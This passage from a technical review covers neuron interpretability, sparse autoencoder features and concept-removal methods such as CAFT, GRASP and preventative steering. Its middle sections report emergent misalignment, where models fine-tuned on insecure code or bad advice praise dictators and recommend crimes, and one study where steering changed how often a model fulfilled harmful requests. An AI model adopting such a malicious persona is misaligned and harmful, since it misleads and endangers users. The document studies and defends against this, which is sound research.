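This layer has as many neurons as concepts, so the mixing doesn't fit a common explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition, one of which is perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. So evidence against superposition doesn't show that neurons are safe to prune.

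### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the view that neurons are hard to read and now argues against it. His main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They concern neurons in its MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately. In many current models, such a neuron computes

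*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

where *g* and *u* are two weighted sums of the layer's inputs. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so *g* acts as a gate. If *g* is 3, SiLU(*g*) is about 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 if *u* is 2, and −5.7 if *u* is −2. The neuron adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push later layers in opposite directions.

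Cammarata calls these two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

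Better tools explain part of the change. One tool used only the text before each activation, so it made a neuron for the *Titanic* appear to have unrelated jobs, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Newer architectures also seem to help. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image network Inception v1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

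He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect neighbouring cases as well. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and how weak an activation one considers. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him.

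For pruning, the figure has two further problems. It counts poles, while pruning removes both poles of a neuron. Neuron 1 in the example would count as two clean poles, grass and beak, yet pruning it damages both scores. An editor could remove only the positive values, which leaves the picture of a beak alone untouched, as the last column of the table shows, but doesn't help when both concepts are present. (This option doesn't exist in the layer that CRAYON pruned, where activations are never negative.)

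The other problem is that a neuron is judged more favourably when the concepts it responds to are related, but related concepts are often the ones a person editing by hand wants to separate. FIND's annotators struggled with neurons that combined nursing with women, which are related in the training data. If neurons tend to pick up concepts related to those they already respond to, they seem likely to pick up a spurious concept that regularly appears with a class.

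Cammarata now thinks that the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If so, the neuron is readable, but pruning it would still affect the recognition of both cats and cars.

The same report quotes several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata himself accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, which is important to anyone who removes neurons one by one.

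### Predicting a neuron from its description

A stricter test of whether a neuron is readable is whether a description of it predicts what it does. For *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few groups of neurons called experts.

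Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since hardly any random text is about, say, Colorado. Someone editing the network would want to know whether the judge could also use the description to rule out closely related passages that don't activate the neuron.

A second test is closer to the editor's problem. The researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. At high activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and a perfect replacement could lower it by 0.08, the guessed values would lower it by about 0.058. The description therefore covers most of what the neuron contributes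 when it is strongly active, but it does not account for about a quarter of the repairable damage.

Weak activations may matter less. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of expert neurons for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This suggests that if a neuron is strongly active on one concept and weakly active on many others, losing the weak activations is not the main risk of removing it. The result doesn't show that an editor could permanently prune 92% of the neurons, because different neurons are weak on different tokens.

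inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, this study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
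|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if every neuron were clear, nobody could read 286,000 of them to understand one token, so an editor first needs a way to narrow them down.

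The 7.8% also leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. If its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all of these neurons together would reduce this to 12% for the same loss. They have not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

A neuron's description is also limited by the text used to produce it. testingthewaters (2026) makes this point about both Goodfire publications in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, and notes that one purpose of interpretability is to find problems that appear in unexpected situations. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Someone who saw only the ten passages that activate it most strongly could easily miss the second role, prune the neuron and never test the model on tornadoes.

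### What a neuron adds to the output

FIND and CRAYON show people the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap look instead at what the neuron adds to the model's output. They use the J-lens, a tool that translates the vectors inside a language model into words. It does this by averaging Jacobians over many positions in many texts. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output changes when an activation changes slightly. When the J-lens is applied to a neuron's fixed vector *w*, it gives the words that the neuron makes more or less likely.

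A neuron can be easier to understand from its output than from the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the model completes a fact about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, but the neuron's output is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

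This is good evidence that many neurons are easier to read than their inputs suggest. But knowing that the neuron means "John" would do little to help an editor who wanted the model to forget the password cracker, since pruning the neuron would also weaken the answer about the Gospel. The 1% figure only concerns the neuron's meaning, not its different uses.

The figure also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute very noisy slopes, which corrupt the average. Their version of the lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

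Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact. A person could therefore read the neurons, but could not remove the fact by removing any one of them. Similarly, disabling most of the neurons in FIND's BiLSTMs had little effect.

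### Where in the network the neurons are

Unlike the SHIFT experiment, the 2026 studies count as neurons only the units directly after the nonlinear step in the MLP layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives reasons to expect this to make a difference. She thinks models pack extra concepts into the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not into MLP neurons. Packing them everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than the packing saved. She also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into separate working parts, which yielded fewer parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

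If she is right, projecting out a direction is the better choice in the residual stream, while pruning could still work inside an MLP layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues provide some support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They found that MLP neurons gave explanations as compact as those from sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control how a model matches verbs to subjects. Marks and colleagues needed well over a thousand neurons to explain half of this behaviour, even in a smaller model. The two results use different measures, but the gap supports the suspicion that SHIFT's comparison disadvantaged neurons.

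The evidence that single neurons are readable is weaker for older image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image network, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components explained the network more completely and were easier to interpret. This fits Cammarata's finding that architecture matters, and it means the Qwen3 results are weak evidence about the networks in most of the pruning experiments, which were small text classifiers or ResNet50s.

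### Sparse autoencoder features as targets

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on how researchers train it. This is a problem for editing features instead of neurons, because the case for doing so assumes that the autoencoder finds the concepts the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, but from different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. Two people correcting the same model could therefore get different lists of features to choose from, though they would have the same neurons, since those are part of the model itself.

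The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Some features in the larger ones captured information the smaller ones had missed, while others were finer versions of features the smaller ones already had. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Ablating the Einstein feature would therefore also remove some evidence for each of these, much as pruning a polysemantic neuron does.

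A feature may also stay inactive when its concept is present, which a person can't see by looking only at the texts that activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test in which a language model writes new texts similar to those that activate a feature, to check whether they activate it too. Many features that looked easy to interpret often failed to activate, and such failures were more common on average in larger autoencoders. If a "she" feature is active on only 70% of the relevant words, ablating it has no effect on the other 30%, where the information about gender must be in other features or in the autoencoder's error.

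An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SHIFT avoids this loss because it keeps the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Later autoencoders may do better.

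Bushnaq also points out that when loss is already low, a small rise can mean a large drop in ability. This caution applies to the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues reported for removing weak neuron activations.

### Comparing the edits themselves

*Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models* (EMNLP 2025) compares four ways of controlling a concept in a model: editing neurons, fine-tuning, changing sparse autoencoder features, and adding steering vectors to the model's activations while it runs. Autoencoder features controlled the concepts most reliably. They also matched people's understanding of the concepts more closely, while neuron editing tended to pick up patterns in the text rather than its meaning.

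The paper also compares the neurons that each method affected. Features and steering vectors affected largely the same neurons as each other, and so did neuron editing and fine-tuning. This result favors features, but mainly for making a model express a concept. A method can be good at that and still leave much of the concept behind when used to remove it.

More recent results are more favourable to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the vectors that individual neurons add to the residual stream to steer open models, and this changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and their J-lens results, so the method needed no labelled examples. Neurons chosen in a similar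 way detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neurons may have done better partly because researchers looked at their outputs, which would address the problem of finding only text patterns. But steering also differs from pruning. One neuron with the right output vector can be enough to steer a model towards a concept, because researchers can add that vector as strongly as they like. To remove the concept, they have to find every neuron that supplies it, and each may have other uses.

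## Blocking a concept while a language model is fine-tuned: Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

By the time someone edits a trained model, the model has already learned to rely on the unwanted concept, often through many neurons. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed blocking the concept during fine-tuning. With their method, CAFT, a person chooses unwanted directions in a language model's activations, and CAFT projects them out at every training step. After training, CAFT removes the projection and the model runs normally.

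### Emergent misalignment

CAFT's main test was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws. The model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked it about other things. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

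*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) explains this as an inference about the code's author. Flawed code with no warning suggests a malicious or reckless writer, and the model adopts that character everywhere. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats the character as a spurious concept because it accompanies every example of the task in the training data. A successful correction would let the model learn to write insecure code without taking on the character. This is a demanding test because the skill and the side effect are so closely related, though few people would want the resulting model.

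### Projecting a concept out at every training step

To find candidate directions, Casademunt and colleagues first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, which made it misaligned. They then calculated the principal components of the differences between its activations and the original model's. As an alternative to principal components, they used sparse autoencoder features, as SHIFT does. They interpreted each direction by reading texts that scored high on it, chose the directions that seemed related to misalignment, and fine-tuned the original model again with those directions blocked.

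Let *U* be a table whose columns are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The program replaces each activation vector *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

This operation also removed the water direction in the three-neuron example, but here it can remove several directions at once. For example, with two neurons and one unwanted direction, *u* = (0.6, 0.8), it changes *h* = (4, 2) to *h*′ = (1.6, −1.2), and the concept's score falls from 4 to 0.

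The projection also changes what the model can learn during training. If the gradient of the loss just after the projection is (1, 0), the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to *u*. Training therefore doesn't push those layers to produce more of the concept at this point, and the later layers can't learn to use it there. The later layers could still get the concept from a part of the model without a projection, so the choice of layers matters.

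To see why the order matters, suppose a model calculates its score as *a* × concept + *b* × task evidence. Both inputs are 1 in every training example, both weights start at 0, and the correct score is 1. Ordinary training raises the two weights equally until each is 0.5.

| | Weight on concept | Weight on task evidence | Score on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
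| Concept removed afterwards | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concept blocked during training, then restored | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the concept after fine-tuning leaves only half the score, so the model needs retraining. Blocking it from the start forces the model to learn the whole task from other evidence. When the program removes the projection, the concept returns to the activations, but the model has not learned to use it for this task.

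A real model usually uses the concept to some extent before fine-tuning, and that use also returns when the projection ends. CAFT can therefore prevent new reliance on a concept but not remove existing reliance. This can be an advantage, since a model may need to represent malicious people to write fiction or recognise fraud. SHIFT, by contrast, keeps its ablations permanently.

### Results on three tasks

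CAFT with principal components reduced misaligned answers about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model for writing code. The reduction was about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, another open model, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) note in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report results for both ways of finding directions in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The last column gives the share of held-out coding tasks on which the model wrote vulnerable code, the skill it was supposed to learn.

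| | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The principal components worked much better than the autoencoder features, although people usually consider such features easier to interpret. With both versions, the model seems to have learned less of the intended skill. The original model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time, and measured from that baseline, CAFT with principal components kept about 83% of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning. However, the CAFT rows appear to come from the original study and the others from new experiments, so small differences may not be meaningful.

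The other two tasks used multiple-choice questions in which a spurious cue agreed with the right answer in every training example. In one task, the cue was a link between gender and profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different subjects, and the model was supposed to answer only one. The test questions reversed the correlation. In the two-question task, the model trained with CAFT learned to answer the right question for some pairs of subjects but not for others.

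As in SHIFT's test, the training data contain no exceptions, so the person has to supply all the missing information by choosing directions. CAFT can fail if no available direction matches the unwanted subject, or if the matching direction also helps with the intended subject.

An outside test was less successful. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that when researchers trained models on documents about invented facts, for example about baking cakes, the training left traces of its subject in the activations. The researchers tried to prevent this in three small models by projecting out five directions in the middle layer, but the traces became only modestly weaker. They removed all five directions without choosing among them, and only in one layer, so this test doesn't show how well CAFT works with human selection.

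### Whether any projection would do

Drake and Eberstadt tested a similar projection while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They projected out one direction, estimated from a misaligned model's answers, and compared this with projecting out a random direction of matched size. Among coherent answers in prose, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% for the random control. Over three runs, the ranges were 0.8–2.0% and 5.1–10.0%. The model still learned most of the narrow skill, writing insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the control.

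Nadaf found the directions before any misaligned model existed. A model reads the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The answer is identical, so any difference in the activations reflects how the speaker was described. This is repeated with different answers and instructions, and the main directions of the resulting differences form the "persona subspace". The subspaces for four unrelated fields overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would.

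The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad advice in one field and measured how many of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

| | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace projected out during training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace projected out during training | 27.5% |

Projecting the same subspace out of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of the misalignment. This is the most direct evidence that it matters whether the subspace is removed during or after fine-tuning, although projection may simply be less effective on a finished model. Adding the subspace to the activations of a model without the harmful training caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, so the directions can cause the behaviour as well as represent it.

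The random control has the same weakness as SHIFT's, because a few random directions out of 5,120 contain very little of a typical activation. Nadaf didn't run a control with directions that the model uses as heavily as the ablated ones.

The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The model gave bad advice in the trained field at a rate of 0.902 after ordinary fine-tuning and never with the projection. Nadaf points out that both measurements used the same alignment score, so a model that behaved well everywhere would automatically fail at the narrow task. Giving reckless advice may also be part of the same character as misbehaving in other fields, which would make the two impossible to separate. Writing insecure code is a more distinct skill, which could explain why Drake and Eberstadt's model kept most of it.

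*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) compared the concepts chosen for blocking with others that affect the model's predictions. Its models read hospital discharge notes and predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. Such models can learn to use templates, separators and other artefacts of the paperwork. A language model labelled sparse autoencoder features, and the researchers blocked a feature only if it was labelled an artefact and unrelated to mortality in each of three separate runs. Unlike CAFT, their method keeps subtracting these features after training.

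Blocking the artefact features improved predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. The choice of features therefore mattered, though losing relevant information would normally hurt predictions. In one of the better results, the probability that the model ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived rose from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the visible artefacts from the text before training gave 0.855, so here too a simpler method did nearly as well. The main reason to remove such artefacts is to make models work better at other hospitals, but the study could not test this because all its notes came from one hospital.

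### Leaving out the person

Two other methods from 2026 choose their targets without asking a person to interpret them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, select a sparse autoencoder feature if strengthening it makes the original model misaligned and weakening it makes a misaligned model behave better. During fine-tuning, they compare each selected feature with its value in the original model. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

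penalty = max(0, new activation − original activation)²

If the original activation is 2, a new value of 5 gives a penalty of 9, and a new value of 1 gives none, so the model can keep using the feature as before. Averaged over six subjects, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by about 4%. Misalignment came back when the researchers trained for longer. Nadaf reports that with the projection, it did not return after a second pass through the data. The projection has no penalty that a lower training loss could offset.

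The method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, GRASP, needs neither an autoencoder nor labelled answers. They argue that researchers should remove the new correlation and leave the concept alone, because the model may have good uses for it. GRASP starts with an ordinary LoRA fine-tune and looks at how each weight matrix changed. It finds the strongest single pattern in the change, which consists of an input direction *v* and an output direction *u*. Then it discards the fine-tuned model and trains again from the start, removing that pattern from each gradient *g*:

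*g*′ = *g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*) *uv*ᵀ

Suppose the gradient has rows (3, 5) and (2, 4), with *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). Then *u*ᵀ*gv* is 5, and the new rows are (3, 0) and (2, 4). GRASP has blocked the update to one link, from the second input to the first output. Projecting *u* out of the layer's output would have blocked the whole first row of the gradient and also removed whatever the original model already produced along *u*.

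This works only if the strongest pattern is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that it will be if the unwanted character is the same in every example while the task varies. Insecure code fits this description because it includes many kinds of flaws. In a simple, repetitive task, the strongest pattern might be the task itself. The researchers suggest that someone could inspect the pattern before removing it, which would bring a person back into the process.

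On insecure code, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.0% and left the rate of vulnerable code at 92.3%, close to the 93.9% of ordinary fine-tuning. A comparison of different edits used a smaller model trained on subtly bad medical advice. Adherence measures how well the model learned to give that advice, from 0 to 5.

| | Misaligned answers | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
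| Projection of activations during training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Projection of activations after training | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

Both projections used output directions that GRASP had found, so their results differed mainly because of how and when the researchers applied them. Projection after training removed the most misalignment but reduced task performance the most, and the model refused to answer 65 of 800 questions. Projection during training preserved task performance but left about half of the misalignment.

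Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also trained a model on financial posts from Reddit, most of them from right-leaning writers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The GRASP model's financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 for content, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 before any fine-tuning. Both kinds of training made the model worse at the task it was supposed to learn, so this test gives little evidence about whether GRASP preserves useful learning.

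The choice of directions may explain why GRASP worked when one of Nadaf's methods did not. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradients instead of the activations, and 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the removal. Those directions came from the activations and accounted for only 0.3% of the change in a misaligned model's weights. GRASP takes its directions from the weight change itself. A direction that reveals a concept in the activations may therefore be the wrong one to block in the weights.

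### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), seems to do the opposite of CAFT. It adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. The direction for "evil", for example, is the model's average activation under an evil instruction minus its average under a helpful one. Suppose a value of 2 along this direction would fit the harmful training data best, and the original model produces 0.

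| During training | Value the model learns to produce |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 |
| Add 3 | −1 |
| Subtract 3 | 5 |
| Project the direction out | 0 |

If the program adds 3, the model can fit the data by producing −1, without becoming more evil. If the program subtracts 3, the model has to produce 5 to fit the data, and it still produces 5 after the subtraction ends. With projection, training doesn't push the value in either direction.

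In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found that preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6% across four datasets. On three of them, it also made the model much worse at the narrow harmful task. The method worked poorly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Ordinary training raised accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%, but steering with an evil vector during training, at the strength used in the other tests, lowered accuracy to 38%.

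Steering can also change behaviour unintentionally. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried to prevent one model from learning to make things up. At the highest steering strength, it still scored 77% for this trait, but the share of harmful requests that it fulfilled fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. When they targeted flattery in another model, that share rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge scores barely moved in either case, so a test of ability alone would have missed both changes.

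Drake and Eberstadt tested subtraction by fully fine-tuning models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the misaligned direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in a model with 32 billion parameters and from 24% to 50% in one with 7 billion, while steering away from random directions caused no increase. They conclude that removing a direction is not a general remedy when the training data are openly harmful. But they did not test projection on these data, and Nadaf's projection did prevent misalignment from bad advice. Nadaf used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the operation or the training method explains the difference.

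## Choosing concepts, then changing the original network to match

CAFT produces an ordinary model with no concept layer, but a person has to block a concept before the model learns to use it. Two methods for image classifiers aim for a similar result in networks that are already trained. They correct a temporary set of concepts, change the original network to match, and then discard the concepts.

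*Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks* (Danek and Ramaswamy, 2026) introduces Concept-aware Network Pruning (CNP), in which a person chooses the concept and a program finds the neurons associated with it. The person judges four concepts instead of the 4,224 filters in VGG-16. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CBM-HNMU, which corrects a concept bottleneck model that imitates the network, then trains the network on the corrected model's outputs.

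### Splitting a layer into four concepts

CNP finds its concepts with disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), a technique from *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022). DRSA divides the activations of one layer into subspaces at right angles to each other. Danek and Ramaswamy split a VGG-16 layer with 512 neurons into four subspaces of 128 dimensions each, using 500 images of the class they wanted to correct. They didn't need a list of concepts or examples of them.

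Unlike principal components, which may include directions that the classifier ignores, DRSA looks for subspaces that affect the answer. The relevance of subspace *k* is

*R*ₖ = (*U*ₖᵀ*a*) · (*U*ₖᵀ*c*)

where *a* is the layer's activations, *U*ₖ is a table of the subspace's directions, and *c* measures how strongly the class score responds to each activation. The values of *c* come from layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind FIND's word clouds.

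Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (1, 7) and responses (0.68, 0.76). The layer represents "watermark" along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "cardboard" along the direction (−0.6, 0.8).

| | Activation | Response of the class score | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Neuron 2 | 7 | 0.76 | 5.32 |
| Watermark direction | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Cardboard direction | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

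The picture contains equal amounts of both concepts, but the classifier relies mainly on the watermark. The relevances of the neurons and of the concepts both add up to 6, because DRSA divides the same total differently. It starts from a random division and adjusts it step by step, favouring subspaces that are highly relevant to some images while keeping the total relevance fairly even across subspaces.

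The person then looks at heatmaps that show which parts of each image contribute through each subspace. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. For this class, the heatmaps for one subspace highlighted the watermark, and those for another highlighted the writing on the box. If some images are labeled for the watermark, a program can also check how well each subspace's relevance ranks watermarked images above the rest.

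Chormai and colleagues had already used such a subspace to correct VGG-16 without pruning anything. They subtracted its above-average relevance from the score for "carton". In a test with cartons and four similar classes, they added watermarks to a quarter of the images that didn't show cartons, which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The subtraction regained 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images regained 4.8 points, but it requires creating those images. Chormai and colleagues suggested pruning irrelevant subspaces as future work.

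### From a concept to a list of filters

CNP starts by setting the chosen subspace to zero, the same projection that CAFT uses. It then calculates how much relevance each filter still has. A filter that mainly served the watermark has little relevance left, so CNP removes it early.

In this example, a filter's relevance is the sum of what it contributes through the watermark subspace and through the other three:

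| | Through watermark | Through the rest | Total before zeroing | Total after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Filter B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Filter C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary pruning removes the filters with the lowest totals, so it would start with C, the only one that carries no watermark signal. CNP would start with A and keep B longest, although most of B's original relevance came from the watermark. Keeping B preserves the other evidence it carries but leaves part of the watermark signal in the network.

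The program removes 5% of the filters at a time until 80% are gone. After each step, it bypasses the added layer and fine-tunes the network for two passes through 650 images of each class. It then switches the layer back on and recalculates the relevances. At the end, it deletes the layer and fine-tunes the network once more.

The projection is therefore active while CNP ranks the filters but not during fine-tuning, when the network can use any watermark signal that remains. CAFT, by contrast, applies its projection during training. CNP also never prunes the layer it split, because it would then have to find the subspaces again. The correction therefore depends on removing enough filters before and after that layer.

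Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025) write that pruning by relevance can preserve accuracy even without fine-tuning. Skipping fine-tuning would make the watermark less likely to return, but Danek and Ramaswamy found that accuracy collapsed when they didn't fine-tune between steps.

### Cartons, crates and watermarks

To show that CNP removes the concept a person chooses, Danek and Ramaswamy removed the "ball" subspace from a classifier for basketball pictures. After pruning, the heatmaps highlighted the ball less and the players, their jerseys and the court more. This didn't correct a mistake in the classifier, because a ball is good evidence of basketball.

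They then tested two pairs of classes with five runs each, on test sets that balanced class and watermark. The results were clearer for cartons and dugongs (sea mammals). CNP had higher overall accuracy than ordinary relevance-based pruning throughout and was better at recognising dugongs in watermarked images. Danek and Ramaswamy's poster gives the largest gain in the worst group as 60%, probably meaning percentage points. Ordinary pruning may make a network rely more on watermarks, so this gain isn't necessarily an improvement on the original network.

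The other pair was crates and packets, which look much more alike. The original network recognised only about 60% of watermarked packets, and CNP did not significantly improve on ordinary pruning. Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that a network relying heavily on a watermark may encode it again in other subspaces during fine-tuning. They could have tested this by finding the subspaces again after each round, but that would have taken too much computation.

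The watermark may also have been in the other subspaces from the start. Average precision measures how well a subspace's relevance picks out watermarked images, with 1 as a perfect score. The carton subspace scored 0.97, but the crate subspace scored only about 0.72. Removing the crate subspace would have left much of the watermark in place even if fine-tuning restored nothing. Danek and Ramaswamy acknowledge that DRSA separates concepts imperfectly, especially concepts that appear in the same part of an image, such as blond hair and light skin.

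This small study tested one network design on two watermark tasks. Compared with ordinary pruning, removing the watermark subspace helped with cartons, but the study had no control that removed a different subspace. *Concept-Aware Pruning for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on the same method, also reports better results than ordinary pruning for under-represented groups.

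### Other ways to find a concept's neurons

A person can also do the reverse and name the concepts to keep. Formica, Bombarda and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components*, wanted to shrink networks for devices with little memory. For each concept, such as "horse", their program builds a decision tree that predicts the concept from neuron activations. The program keeps the neurons in the tree's reliable rules and prunes the others in the layers it analyses. On ten classes of photographs, this made those layers of a VGG-19 network much smaller with acceptable accuracy. The method isn't a safe way to remove spurious concepts, however, because if most of the horses stand on grass, a neuron that detects grass helps to predict "horse" and the program may keep it.

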